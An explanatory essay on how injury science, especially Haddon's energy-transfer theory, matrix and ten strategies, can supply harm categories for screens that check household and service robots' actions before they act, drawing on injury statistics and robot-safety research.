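# Using injury science to classify harm when screening the actions of household and service robots

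## What is action screening, and why does a robot's screen need a theory of harm?

An action screen checks a robot's next action before the robot performs it. Given the scene and the proposed action, it returns one of four answers: allow the action, change it, ask a person, or refuse. "Robot" here means the machine together with the AI model that plans for it. Older robots follow a fixed program, so their makers can work through its dangers in advance. A robot that plans with an AI model makes up its steps as it goes, in kitchens and corridors that weren't designed for robots, so the screen has to check each step as it comes up.

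Robots are already common in homes, though few resemble the butlers of science fiction. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a reprint of a press release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports that almost 34.2 million consumer robots, mainly domestic machines for the mass market, were sold in 2025, up 37% in a year. Sales of professional service robots, which carry goods, guide visitors and clean floors, came to almost 250,000 (also reported in IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application*, 2026). About 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold for commercial use, and many humanoid applications still need a remote human operator. IFR surveyed a sample of 238 suppliers and did not estimate sales for the rest of the industry, so the true totals are presumably higher. Humanoids are also marketed for private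 homes. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) describes one that cleans for €26 an hour.

### From a request to the motors

Suppose someone asks a household robot to look after the plants. Motors can't execute that request directly, so a language model, or a vision-language model that takes in camera images as well as text, first breaks it into subtasks: find the watering can, fill it, carry it to the windowsill, pour. In one common design, each subtask then goes to a conventional controller, software that works out joint angles and forces and drives the motors. A newer design merges these stages into a single vision-language-action model, which takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embodied AI* that such a model treats control as predicting the next token (one of the small units into which the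 model cuts its data) in a sequence that mixes images and words.

A screen fits most easily into the first design, between the subtask and the controller. There the next step is a short phrase, such as "water the plant", and a second model can compare it with the camera image before the robot moves. A vision-language-action model may never produce such a phrase. Its designers then have to make it output its next step as text, or screen something harder to interpret, such as the arm's predicted path.

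In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained small vision-language models to screen a robot's actions. Given an image *I* and a candidate action *a*, the screen returns a yes-or-no verdict on risk, a risk category, and a text description of what makes the action dangerous, or R: (I, a) → (r_bin, r_type, h). The planner can then use this output to revise its plan. They separated screening from planning because planners that check for danger on their own tend to miss risky steps when they prioritize the task and flag risks everywhere when they prioritize safety.

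Action screening differs from most of what robot engineers call physical safety, which is mainly about what the robot's own body might do to a person. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025, most of them on physical safety, where recent work emphasises avoiding collisions, building machines that give way on contact, and keeping control after a hardware fault or a fall. But a robot can pour water slowly and gently, without touching anyone, and still leave a wet power strip that shocks the next person to reach for the plug.

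### Danger lies in the pairing of action and scene

In Choi and colleagues' power strip example, a plant stands on a windowsill with a power strip directly below it. If the robot waters the plant, water may spill onto the strip. Moving the strip out of the way removes that danger without creating another. The phrase "water the plant" isn't alarming, and a photograph of the windowsill shows only slight carelessness, so a screen that used just one of them could not reliably tell whether the action was dangerous.

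A *hazard* is an object or condition that could cause harm, here the strip under the pot. *Harm* means injury, such as a shock or a burn, and doesn't include damage to the furniture. *Risk* applies to an action in a scene, and safety engineers usually use the word to mean both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Choi and colleagues record risk as yes or no, which is convenient for training a model but can hide the difference between a few drops from a small can and a litre poured in haste.

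A screen can make two kinds of error. It can let a dangerous action through, which is a *missed danger*, or mark a safe action as dangerous, which is a *false alarm*. False alarms are often less harmful than missed dangers, but they can also lead to injury. If a robot refuses to move the power strip out from under the plant, the next person to water the plant could get a shock.

Choi and colleagues varied the hazard and the action separately so that their data would contain both kinds of trap. Applied to the windowsill, their four types of case look roughly like this:

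| Scene | Proposed step | Correct verdict | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant above a power strip | Water the plant | Dangerous | Missed danger |
| Plant above a power strip, unstable table nearby | Put the plant on the table | Dangerous, because the pot may fall | Right verdict, wrong reason |
| Plant above a power strip | Move the power strip | Safe | False alarm |
| Plant with no power strip below | Water the plant | Safe | False alarm |

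Even the "safe" rows depend on assumptions. Moving the strip is safe if the strip is dry and its cord is undamaged. If someone watered the plant ten minutes earlier, moving the strip may be unsafe, and the camera may not show the water.

The same pattern has killed people in workplaces. In 2015 a driverless forklift at a water-bottling company in Washington State stopped because its sensors had detected an object in its path. In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, a post for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe what investigators believe happened next. A 45-year-old dock coordinator tried to pull a piece of plastic off the forks without first putting the machine into emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the sensors' path. Once he had removed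 the plastic, the forklift resumed work and lowered its forks, which fatally crushed him. Resuming when the path is clear is a sensible rule for an empty aisle, but the forklift had no way to distinguish an empty aisle from one with a man under its forks.

### A screen's categories set its limits

Someone has to decide what counts as dangerous before a screen can detect it. Choi and colleagues' screen assigns each danger to one of seven categories, which shaped both its training data and its test cases. The researchers divided the categories into 24 patterns by which a risk can arise. Human experts wrote seed scenarios for each pattern, and a language model, GPT-5.1, expanded them into about 2,400 scenarios. The researchers used these to produce the 15,100 image-action pairs that trained the screen. They wrote the 329 test cases independently of the training data, but started from the same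 seven categories.

Suppose a robot told to mop the hall fills a bucket, sets it down and goes to fetch the mop while a toddler plays in the next room. *10 Leading Causes of Injury Deaths, United States, 2024*, a chart from CDC, the American public health agency, shows drowning as the leading cause of injury death at ages one to four, with 492 deaths in all settings, and suffocation as the leading cause in infants, with 1,041. Neither has its own category among the seven, so a screen could score perfectly on the test without ever having been shown a drowning hazard. If the people labelling the data think only in terms of the seven categories, they may even mark a picture of a toddler near a full bucket "safe" in the training set.

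However, the models behind these screens learn a great deal about the world before anyone trains them on hazards, and one may well flag the bucket even if nobody gave it the word "drowning". A yes-or-no verdict does not strictly need a category, so missing categories limit a model less than they would limit a written checklist. Still, training rewards the model for reproducing its examples, and relying on it to catch hazards its designers left out is a poor way to build a safety device. Only tests can show how much the choice of categories changes a screen's accuracy.

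### Could injury records supply the categories?

Ideally, the categories would come from records of how people actually get hurt. Choi and colleagues partly did this by consulting the World Health Organization's classification of diseases and a US database of product injuries. But such records contain thousands of kinds of mishap, so someone still had to choose which to include.

Injury counts are of limited help. In the United States, 107,800 people died of preventable injuries at home in 2024, according to the National Safety Council, a non-profit. Another 30.2 million injuries at home, about one for every 11 people in the country, were serious enough for a medical consultation. That is more than in workplaces, public places and motor-vehicle crashes combined. So the home is a dangerous place to put a new machine, but the deaths are very unevenly spread across causes. The National Safety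 Council attributes 58,300 of them to poisoning, mainly drug overdoses, and 32,500 to falls. The remaining 17,000 or so had other causes, none of which accounts for more than 3% of all the deaths.

A designer who ranked dangers by these deaths would put overdoses first and electric shock far down the list, although a robot rarely causes an overdose by putting an object in the wrong place. The ranking also changes with severity and age. In the National Safety Council's *Top 10 Preventable Injuries*, which uses 2023 data from all settings, falls account for 35% of emergency department visits for preventable nonfatal injuries, being struck by or against something for 11%, and poisoning drops to about 7%. Among people 65 and over, falls are also the leading cause of injury death, so the harms a screen most needs to catch depend a good deal on who lives in the house.

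All of these figures describe homes in which people do the chores. Records of robot-related injuries are sparse and come almost entirely from workplaces. In *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) cite 41 robot-related deaths in the US census of fatal occupational injuries for 1992 to 2017, most of which involved a worker being struck or crushed. They also cite 77 robot-related incidents with severe injuries in reports to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for 2015 to 2022. The two counts cover different periods and degrees of injury, so they can't be added together or used to show a trend.

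Suresh and colleagues compiled the largest set of robot injury claims so far, 1,076 over twenty years in one state. Schoonover and colleagues had already complained that injury data systems have no standard classification codes for robot-related injuries, which makes their frequency hard to establish, and that the systems seldom record in detail how an incident happened. Suresh and colleagues therefore searched the free-text descriptions of claims for words such as "cobot", "AGV" and "mechanical arm", along with misspellings like "robto". Three reviewers checked the 2,399 results by hand and kept fewer than half.

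The retained claims provide much more evidence about injuries in factories than in homes. Three-quarters come from manufacturing, and fixed-base robots account for 87% of the claims, compared with 6% for mobile robots. Contact with objects and equipment is the largest class of event, at 58%. Overexertion follows at 21%, which includes workers who strained their backs lifting robot parts, so "robot-related" injuries do not always involve a robot's action. Falls, slips and trips make up only 11% of claims but 30% of the costs.

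It is not even clear whether robot-related injuries are rising or falling. Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the period, but Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of industrial injuries rising after the introduction of AI-controlled robots. Suresh and colleagues lacked reliable employee counts, so they could not calculate rates. They also think their total is an undercount, because the state scheme leaves out many workers and some injured workers never file a claim.

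Databases of AI incidents do not fill this gap. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three of them for fatal or near-fatal events and found over 50 that involved robots. Well over 30 were autonomous vehicle crashes and about 15 involved weapons or other military uses, leaving very few for all other kinds of robot. In a substantial portion of the incidents, no AI controlled the machine.

Injuries from robots in private homes are even harder to trace, because they enter neither the compensation files nor OSHA's reports. Product recalls sometimes describe incidents in homes. CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards*, a notice from the US consumer product regulator, lists ten reports of pool-cleaning robots that overheated or caught fire, nine with property damage and none with injuries. An action screen would not have helped, because the product was faulty and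 some of the robots were not running a task.

The designer of a screen therefore cannot rely on the data to supply the categories, and has two options. One is a hazard list, a set of named dangers that the makers of a benchmark, product or standard draw up by judgement and extend when something new goes wrong. The other is to derive the categories from injury science's theory that harm occurs when energy reaches the body faster, or in larger amounts, than the body can bear. Under this theory, watering the plant is hazardous because spilled water can give an electric current a path to a person. The bucket in the hall is harder for both the theory and the list to handle.

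## Why does injury science treat harm as energy transfer?

Injury science took its theory of harm from the study of infectious disease. Epidemiologists had traced many infections to particular microbes, and in the 1940s a few researchers began to ask whether injuries such as burns and fractures also had a necessary cause. By 1961 two of them had concluded that this cause was energy. If they were right, the designer of an action screen could start from a few forms of energy and identify the hazards each could create, including some that nobody had listed.

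### Gordon and the loose board

In 1949 John Gordon, an epidemiologist at Harvard, published *The Epidemiology of Accidents*, which showed that injuries, like infections, vary with the season, differ between town and country, and sometimes strike many people at once. As Hulme and Finch recount in *From monocausality to systems thinking* (2015), Gordon compared a typhoid outbreak in a circus troupe with a nightclub fire and found that deaths in both clustered sharply at the start.

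Anything with a pattern probably has causes that someone can find, so the comparison undercut the habit of blaming accidents on bad luck. William Haddon, a physician who ran the US federal highway safety agency, went further in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), writing that all known distributions of injuries are far from random. He included the textbook exception, horse kicks in the Prussian cavalry. Counts of those kicks fit the Poisson distribution, the formula for events that happen independently at a constant average rate, but Haddon pointed out that Prussian cavalrymen weren't distributed randomly across history, and neither were the men among them who worked with horses.

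Gordon analysed injuries with the three terms that epidemiologists use for disease. The *host* is the person who may be injured, the *environment* is the surroundings, and the *agent* is whatever does the damage. He treated objects, such as a glass-panelled door, as agents, and likened a loose board in a home accident to the germ in an infection. Haddon thought this was a mistake, because typhoid always requires the typhoid bacterium but a wrist can break without a loose board. The designer of a screen could easily repeat the mistake by treating the power strip under the plant as the cause of a shock, when a lamp or a toaster could deliver the same shock and the strip can't deliver any while it is unplugged.

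Another researcher, King, came closer in the same year with a list of "stresses" that make accidents more frequent. The list included essentially all the forms of energy that later writers counted as agents, but also ageing and poor nutrition, which according to Haddon only make a person easier to injure.

### De Haven and the long falls

The first measurements came from the inventor Hugh De Haven. In 1917, while he was serving in the Canadian Royal Flying Corps, his training plane collided with another in mid-air, and he was the only survivor. Ramsey (2015) writes in *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)* that De Haven spent the rest of his service collecting the bodies of other casualties, and came to believe that engineers could have prevented many of the injuries he saw. Most people at the time thought that anyone who survived an air crash had been lucky.

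De Haven returned to the subject in 1935, after he saw a car accident that badly injured the driver's face. He dropped eggs onto foam from a height of ten feet, studied head injuries in hospital patients who had fallen, and collected newspaper reports of people who had survived long drops. In his 1942 paper on falls of 50 to 150 feet, he calculated the forces in eight such cases and compared them with the injuries. As late as 1941, according to Ramsey, New York's chief medical examiner held that nobody could generalise about injuries from one person to another, because no two humans were alike.

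The falls showed that a healthy body can survive large forces if they are very brief. In Haddon's summary, the outcome depends on the conditions of the impact, not just its speed, and on the body's *injury threshold*, the amount or rate of energy transfer above which it suffers damage.

Suppose a person falls from a height *h* and stops over a distance *d*, which is how far the surface and the body give way. Ignoring air resistance, the average deceleration is *h/d* times gravity. A 35-metre fall that ends within 5 centimetres decelerates the body at an average of 700 times gravity. If the stop takes half a metre, the average is 70 times gravity, although the speed at impact is the same.

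*35 m Vertical Free Fall*, a medical case report, describes a patient who fell about 35 metres onto the roof of a toilet container. The patient hit the roof at a calculated 26.2 metres per second, with about 24,000 joules of kinetic energy. The roof, a thin steel sheet over ten centimetres of foam and a layer of chipboard, broke. The patient needed resuscitation but survived, and moved to a rehabilitation centre after 21 days. A roof that breaks makes the stop longer and absorbs energy that would otherwise go into the body.

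De Haven's cases need careful interpretation because he chose people who had survived. Snyder (1963) did the same in *Human survivability of extreme impacts in free fall*, which examined 137 survivors of falls of up to 275 feet. Such cases show what a body can withstand, but not how often people die. *Survival following a vertical free fall from 300 feet*, which describes a climber who survived, cites a study of 287 fall victims in which everyone who fell eight storeys or more died. Height is therefore still a good rough guide when little else is known, and American trauma surgeons use a fall of more than 20 feet as one criterion for taking an adult to a trauma centre. De Haven's result is still useful to designers, who can often change what a person lands on even when they can't prevent the fall.

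In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, a talk from the late 1960s, Haddon credited De Haven with starting a different view of the field. Nearly everyone else had treated road safety as a matter of preventing crashes, while De Haven asked how people could survive the crashes that still happened.

### Five forms of energy

In 1961 James Gibson, an experimental psychologist at Cornell, made the general claim that injuries "can be produced only by some energy interchange", in a passage that Haddon quotes. Gibson started from perception. Energy constantly reaches the body as light, warmth and pressure. Some of it stimulates the senses, some makes the body adjust, and some injures. He therefore proposed sorting sources of injury by the form of energy involved (mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical). He thought such an analysis could be "exhaustive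 and conceptually clear".

Haddon reached essentially the same view three months later. He had attended part of the conference for which Gibson wrote, but had not heard or read Gibson's paper. Haddon's version is more useful for screening robot actions because he also worked out how energy reaches the person and why the same dose hurts some people and not others.

He started from the way medicine names things. Before doctors know what causes a condition, they name it after its appearance or circumstances, as with infantile paralysis or Legionnaires' disease. When they find the cause, they regroup the cases around it. Scurvy, for instance, becomes ascorbic acid deficiency. "Burn" and "fall" are still names of the older, descriptive kind. A burn is a type of damage, which a hot pan, a drain cleaner or a sun lamp can all produce. A fall is a type of event. Regrouping by cause splits the burns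 up and puts falls together with cuts and crushed fingers:

| Everyday description | Injury agent | What carries it to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Burn from a hot pan | Thermal energy | The pan |
| Burn from drain cleaner | Chemical energy | The bottle and its contents |
| Burn from a sun lamp | Radiant energy | The lamp |
| Shock from a wet power strip | Electrical energy | The strip and the water |
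| Cut from a falling knife | Mechanical energy | The knife |
| Dog bite | Mechanical energy | The dog |
| Fall downstairs | Mechanical energy | The person's own moving body |

Haddon used "agent" in the strict sense of classic epidemiology. An injury agent is something in the environment that must act on the body for a specific kind of damage to occur. A scald, for example, cannot occur without heat. The agent is necessary but not sufficient, because a person must also be exposed to a large enough dose of it.

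### What carries the energy, and whom it reaches

Haddon called the objects in the table's last column *vehicles*, by analogy with the water or milk that carries an infection. A living carrier, such as the dog, is a *vector*. He compared people who confuse the vehicle with the agent to a malaria researcher who didn't distinguish the mosquito from the parasite it carries.

Separating the agent from the vehicle matters for prevention because many measures change only the vehicle. For example, a robot can move a power strip even though it can't remove electricity from the kitchen. One object can also carry several agents. A full kettle carries thermal energy when it has just boiled, electrical energy if its cord is frayed, and mechanical energy if it slides off a shelf. A screen that treats all kettles as dangerous will mark a cold one on the counter as a hazard, and a screen that checks kettles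 only for scald risk may miss the frayed cord.

Researchers still confuse the agent, which is the energy, with the vehicle that carries it. *The Application of the Haddon Matrix to Public Health Readiness* (2005) uses Haddon's table for planning prevention, with a single "agent/vehicle" column that lists worn tyres and worn brakes alongside the car's momentum. *Utilizing Haddon matrix to assess nonfatal commercial fishing injury factors* (2023) follows Haddon more closely, treating energy as the agent and the vehicle as what brings it to the host. Looser usage may do little harm in a planning meeting, where everyone knows what worn brakes do, but it would do more in training data, because a model would learn to treat the object and the energy as interchangeable.

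Hosts also differ in their resistance to injury, which Haddon compared with resistance to infection. Haemophilia and brittle bone disease lower resistance to injury from birth, and osteoporosis can lower it later in life. A robot's nudge that a healthy adult would hardly notice could break the hip of someone with fragile bones, although the agent, the vehicle and the amount of energy are the same. If a screen has no information about the people in a home, its designers have to assume how fragile those people are. The safe assumption is that someone is fragile, which will produce more false alarms in a house full of healthy adults.

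Whether energy causes injury also depends on how fast it is transferred. Haddon's example is the astronaut, whose body gains a huge amount of mechanical energy during launch and loses it on return. Astronauts are unharmed because the transfer is slow enough to keep the forces below the injury threshold for a fit adult. John Stapp, an air force surgeon, tested the principle on himself by riding a rocket sled. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) reports that Stapp, properly restrained, went from 632 miles per hour to rest in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury. Similarly, a long warm bath puts far more heat into the body than a second's contact with a hot pan, but the pan burns because it heats a small patch of skin faster than the skin can carry the heat away.

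### Where does injury end and disease begin?

Energy can also damage the body slowly, so Haddon suggested defining injuries as damage from energy exchanges that appears within 48 hours, and usually much sooner. The limit is that long because some injuries take time to appear. A car crash does its damage in less than a tenth of a second, but whiplash may not show for a day or more. The limit still excludes lead poisoning, which takes longer to develop, and most infections, since few apart from cholera have such a short incubation period.

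Haddon did not consider the line between injury and disease very important. He and Susan Baker, an injury epidemiologist, had noticed that the same agent can cause either. Brief exposure to a concentrated toxic gas causes what doctors call an injury, while years of exposure to low concentrations of it cause lung disease. Large forces injure the spine, and smaller forces over a long period cause disc disease. Haddon saw no logical reason why the speed of the damage should decide whether researchers study it or how urgently anyone prevents it. He had argued elsewhere that "injury" might cover damage from any necessary and specific agent, however slowly it acts.

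He suspected that the distinction between injury and disease came from ordinary language. People could always see what a spear or a falling tree had done, whereas diseases seemed to have no cause. His informants found separate words for injury and disease in many languages, including Arabic and Yoruba, though Navajo may be an exception.

The line affects which actions a robot's screen is likely to catch. Suppose a cleaning robot sprays a strong product in a closed bathroom every day. One heavy application might leave someone coughing that evening, and a screen could reasonably stop it. Light applications might damage the person's lungs over several years without any one of them looking dangerous. A 48-hour definition would exclude this slow damage from screening, although the person breathing the fumes would probably want it included.

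### Is the list of energies complete?

Gibson's classification is "exhaustive" only if every injury involves a transfer of energy to the body and the five forms cover every kind of energy that can cause injury.

The five forms hold up fairly well, though later writers draw the boundaries differently. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, list ionizing radiation where Gibson had radiant energy. Read literally, their list excludes a laser beam that damages an eye, unless the beam counts as heat. A designer can avoid this gap by using Gibson's broader term.

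The claim that every injury involves a damaging transfer of energy is harder to defend. Water in a drowning child's lungs keeps oxygen out without crushing or burning anything. Carbon monoxide and cyanide also kill without delivering much energy to the body. Haddon knew this and widened the theory. He held that the agent was energy in most injuries and, in the rest, a substance that interferes with the body's normal energy exchange. Frostbite needed a further extension, because the harm comes from a lack of heat. Baker and Haddon were more cautious, and described poisoning and drowning only as "analogous categories" to which similar principles of prevention apply. A later definition, in *GIS and Injury Prevention and Control*, lists the five forms of energy and adds a lack of vital elements such as oxygen.

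Gibson's five forms of energy do not cover every injury, so the designer should also ask whether each action could cut a person off from something the body needs, or stop the body from using it. Refusing to call drowning an injury would make the five forms complete by definition, but it would not help a designer whose robot might leave full buckets in the hall.

If the amended list is complete, the correct answer to at least one of these questions is yes for any action that injures someone. A hazard list can't guarantee this, because its makers can't know what they have left out. But the amended list covers only the kinds of agent, and the number of vehicles has no limit. A model can also misjudge a scene and answer a question incorrectly.

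### Unlisted hazards and coarse categories

Treating harm as energy transfer could help a screen catch hazards that nobody has listed. Suppose someone asks a household robot to unpack a suitcase held shut by a stretched elastic cord with metal hooks. Few people listing household dangers would think of the cord. A screen could still identify the danger by checking where energy is stored, what would release it and who is in its path. The cord stores mechanical energy, unhooking it releases that energy almost at once, and the hook could hit a child leaning over the suitcase. The same checks apply to a garage door spring or a jar of fermenting fruit.

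The screen may not need much detail to act on the answer. Haddon observed that evacuating the area around a chemical plant fire protects people even if nobody knows which toxic substances are in the smoke. Similarly, a robot can ask the child to step back without calculating how far the hook would fly.

Energy is everywhere, so its presence alone is not a reason for alarm, as the presence of typhoid bacteria in a well would be. In a kitchen, anything above floor level could fall and anything that moves could hit someone. Baker and Haddon name mechanical energy as the agent in the majority of injuries, including most of those that involve vehicles, falls and weapons, so one of the five categories holds most of the cases. A screen that reported "mechanical energy" whenever a robot lifted a plate would be correct every time but would give the planner no reason to change the action. To be useful,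 the screen would also have to assess whether the energy could plausibly reach someone in a harmful dose.

Hulme and Finch have a broader objection. They accept that the energy theory is foundational to injury control, but they think research on sports injuries has concentrated too much on the forces acting on an athlete's body and too little on coaches, rules and policy. They note that by the 1950s students of disease were already moving from single agents to models with many interacting causes. The same criticism applies in a home. Electrical energy explains how a wet power strip gives someone a shock, but not why the flat has so few sockets that the strip ended up under a plant. This limitation is serious for a housing authority but matters less for a screen, which has to judge the next action in the home as it is.

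Coarse categories are a more immediate problem for the screen, and the obvious remedy is to divide them. Mechanical energy could be split into falls, cuts, crushing and blows, which call for different precautions, such as putting a knife in a sheath or drawer, or drying a wet floor. But these are descriptive categories of the kind Haddon wanted to replace, and the theory gives no rule for where to stop dividing. The designer still has to choose the subdivisions by judgement, much as the makers of a hazard list do. Starting from energy does provide a way to check the result, because every subdivision has to fall under a known agent, and an agent with no subdivisions points to a gap.

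## How does the Haddon matrix work, and where does a robot fit in it?

A robot that knows a pan of oil carries thermal energy still has to choose what to do with it. It could let the oil cool, put a lid on the pan, wait for a child to leave the kitchen or fetch an adult. Haddon devised two tools for finding such options. The *Haddon matrix* is a table that sorts them by when they take effect and what they change. The *ten strategies* list the general ways to reduce damage from a hazard.

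### Three phases and a machine that catches a hand

The matrix grew out of road safety. In the talk from the late 1960s, Haddon divided the problem into three phases. Drunk drivers and blown tyres belong to the pre-crash phase because they make a crash more likely. A steering shaft that points at the driver's chest belongs to the crash phase because it makes the same crash do more harm. Poor emergency care belongs to the post-crash phase. Haddon said that at least one car in five would at some time be in a crash that injured an occupant, in response to people who argued that crashes were too rare for car makers to plan for.

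For injuries in general, the phases are pre-event, event and post-event. Baker and Haddon explained them with polio. Before the vaccine, keeping children away from swimming pools during an epidemic was a pre-event measure, since it reduced their exposure to the virus. Vaccination works in the event phase, because it prevents paralysis when the virus reaches the child. Treatment and rehabilitation belong to the post-event phase.

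The matrix crosses these phases with three factors: the human, the vehicle (or vector) and the environment, which users often split into physical and social parts. In 1980 Haddon filled one in for an industrial machine that can catch a worker's hand:

| Phase | Human | Vehicle (the machine) | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Make workers better at avoiding injury | Shield the moving parts | Provide better supervision |
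| Event | Don't hire workers with low injury thresholds | Automatic shut-off and alarm when the machine catches someone | Alarms that other people can set off |
| Post-event | Teach workers how to respond when injured | Emergency release for a hand still trapped after the machine stops | Emergency care and rehabilitation |
| Results | Injured people | Damaged equipment | Disrupted surroundings and society |

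The bottom row records the outcome and its costs, and Haddon added one more cell for the grand total.

The machine's column shows how measures in different phases back each other up. A shield keeps the hand out. If the shield fails, the shut-off limits the damage, and the release then frees the hand. In the human column, turning away workers who injure easily would often be illegal discrimination today. A household robot can't choose who lives in the house anyway, so it can only allow for the residents' fragility.

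In 1998, the injury researcher Carol Runyan advised placing each measure in the phase in which it works. A smoke alarm is an event-phase measure even if someone installed it years before the fire. The person using the matrix also has to decide what counts as the event. In a house fire, it could be the moment someone drops a cigarette, the moment the sofa ignites or the moment the smoke overcomes a child. Runyan considered this choice arbitrary but important, because it determines what counts as before and after the event.

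### Ten ways to reduce the damage

Haddon considered the ten strategies more satisfactory than the matrix in many respects. The first version, a short 1970 paper called *On the Escape of Tigers*, dealt only with energy. By 1980 Haddon had extended the list to every environmental hazard, including germs, oil spills and even governments that wage war. The household instances below are new:

| Strategy | Household instance |
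|---|---|
| 1. Prevent the creation of the hazard | Don't mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, which would give off chlorine gas |
| 2. Reduce the amount of it | Boil one cup of water, not a full kettle |
| 3. Prevent its release | Fasten a tall bookcase to the wall |
| 4. Change the rate or spread of its release | Let the steam out of a pressure cooker gradually |
| 5. Separate it from people in time or space | Mop the stairs while everyone is out |
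| 6. Put a barrier in between | Close the stair gate |
| 7. Change its basic qualities | Give a child a plastic cup, not a glass one |
| 8. Make people more resistant | Treat a resident's osteoporosis |
| 9. Begin to counter the damage | Hold a burn under cool running water |
| 10. Stabilize, repair and rehabilitate | Help with exercises after a hip fracture |

Runyan and Baker value the first strategy because it makes people ask whether a hazard has to exist. They apply it to products such as all-terrain vehicles and dangerous toys. A robot could apply it to its own plans, because it creates some kitchen hazards itself when it boils water or takes out a knife. The robot can often use the second to sixth strategies without help, but strengthening a person's bones requires a doctor.

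The wider list also applies to the bucket in the hall, without anyone having to decide whether drowning is a transfer of energy. A robot can fetch the mop before it fills the bucket, or shut the toddler's door. Some options from the list are weak. Filling the bucket only halfway, for example, would help little because a toddler can drown in a few centimetres of water.

### Protection that needs no cooperation

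In the early 1960s Haddon began to call a measure *active* if it requires much action from the people it protects, and *passive* if it requires none. Purifying a city's water is passive, and telling everyone to boil theirs is active. Most measures fall between the two. Haddon argued that proven passive measures should have priority because public health agencies had consistently found them more effective. Electricity was the model case, because insulation, fuses and circuit breakers protect people who never think about them. For cars and guns, many people still assumed that the way to prevent injuries was for the public to behave better.

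Baker and Haddon supported this preference with evidence on seat belts. In one American community with two television cables, researchers repeatedly showed one group of viewers professionally made messages about wearing belts, but those viewers did not wear belts any more often. A national version would have cost about seven million dollars. Warning buzzers and lights in 1972 cars had no substantial effect either, since most people found ways round them. In 1974 cars, which wouldn't start until the people in front had fastened their belts, about half of drivers wore them, compared with a quarter in other cars. Baker and Haddon preferred the airbag, which inflates without the driver having to do anything.

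The airbag also shows how passive protection can go wrong. As Ryerson, Long and colleagues (2019) recount in *Safety at the edge*, its designers assumed that passengers would sit upright and be the size of an adult man. Airbags then killed children and shorter women in front seats, and manufacturers kept installing them until research identified the problem. Passive protection relies on the designer's assumptions about the person, who may have no chance to correct them.

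The same choice applies when screening a robot's actions. Moving the power strip before watering the plant protects everyone in the house, including people who never knew about the danger. Calling out "hot pan" protects only those who hear, understand and move. Asking a person is also an active measure, though it can look like the cautious option. Someone who gets twenty questions a day from a robot may start approving them without reading, much as drivers got around the buzzers. Asking makes the most sense when the person knows something the robot can't see, such as whether the strip is live.

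### From options to a decision

Haddon warned that neither the matrix nor the ten strategies provide "a formula or guide for action in specific cases". People have to judge each case at least partly on its own merits, and the analysis only helps them find and compare ways to carry out a policy they have already chosen.

A filled matrix does not show whether an action is dangerous. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to automate the method, because a screen has to return a verdict on one action in one kitchen. A language model could list precautions in all nine cells for a robot carrying a glass of water, so the number of available precautions is a poor measure of the danger. The matrix is better suited to finding safer options. Designers can fill one in for each type of task before they sell the robot, and a model can search the cells for a safer alternative once the screen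 has judged an action dangerous.

Runyan's 1998 paper tried to fill part of this gap by adding a third dimension, a set of criteria for choosing among the measures in the cells. The suggested criteria are effectiveness, cost, freedom, equity, stigma, the preferences of the people affected, and feasibility. Runyan left feasibility until last because considering it early can rule out good ideas that only look impractical. In one example, a town wants fewer deaths from fires started by cigarettes. Firefighters could install free smoke alarms for poor residents, who might find it humiliating to prove their income with tax records. The alternative is to make manufacturers sell cigarettes that put themselves out, which restricts the manufacturers' freedom.

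Planners can compare such options in words or with numbers. To use numbers, they give each option a rating *r* on each criterion and each criterion a weight *w*, then add up *w × r* to get the option's total. Suppose a robot is about to carry hot oil through a kitchen with a child in it. Locking the child out might rate 5 for effectiveness and 1 for freedom, while clipping a lid onto the pan might rate 4 and 5. With equal weights, the lid scores 9 and the lock 6. If effectiveness counts five times as much as freedom, the lock scores 26 and the lid 25. The arithmetic is easy to automate, but someone still has to choose the weights, and a parent might choose different ones from the robot's insurer.

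### Which cells do people fill?

Users of the matrix fill some cells far more than others, although it should encourage them to look for measures in every cell. *Intervention Strategies Used in Sport Injury Prevention Studies* (Vriend, Gouttebarge and colleagues, 2017) sorted 155 studies of ways to prevent acute sports injuries. Pre-event measures were tested in 63% of the studies, event measures in 28% and post-event measures in 5%, and the rest covered several phases. The post-event share is low partly because the only post-event measures the review counted were those against repeat injuries. More than half of the studies (55%) tested ways to change the athlete, mostly through training, while 12% tested changes to the setting and 9% dealt with rules.

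Studies of neglected measures were often more likely to report a statistically significant effect. For some rarely tested types, such as rule changes, at least three-quarters of the studies did so, a higher proportion than for training programmes and protective equipment. This is weak evidence that researchers have focused on the wrong measures, because some of these cells hold only one or two studies, and Vriend and colleagues did not assess the quality of any study. Most studies of rules and settings also lacked a separate control group, so other changes over the same period could explain some of their results.

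Road safety research also focuses more on the pre-event phase, but less on the human. *Extending classic Haddon's matrix for road safety promotion* (Derakhshani, Sadeghi-Bazarghani and colleagues, 2019) lists 76 distinct factors in road injuries, drawn from 57 articles. Of these, 41 belong to the pre-event phase, and the vehicles and equipment column has the most factors, with 26.

Researchers who use the matrix to plan prevention can still leave large parts of it empty. In *Social Determinants of Health and Injury Among Children*, Goodon, Gawaziuk and colleagues (2025) compared 9,853 children admitted to a Canadian hospital for injuries with 49,442 uninjured children, and proposed 12 measures for the groups at higher risk. Most of the measures involve education, and they labelled ten of them active and the other two "active and passive". Their matrix has no vehicle column, so it has no obvious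 place for a safer bicycle or farm machine, and they proposed nothing for the physical or social environment after an injury. *Pedestrian Safety Among High School Runners*, a study of runners hit by vehicles, concentrates by design on the host, the social environment and the pre-event phase.

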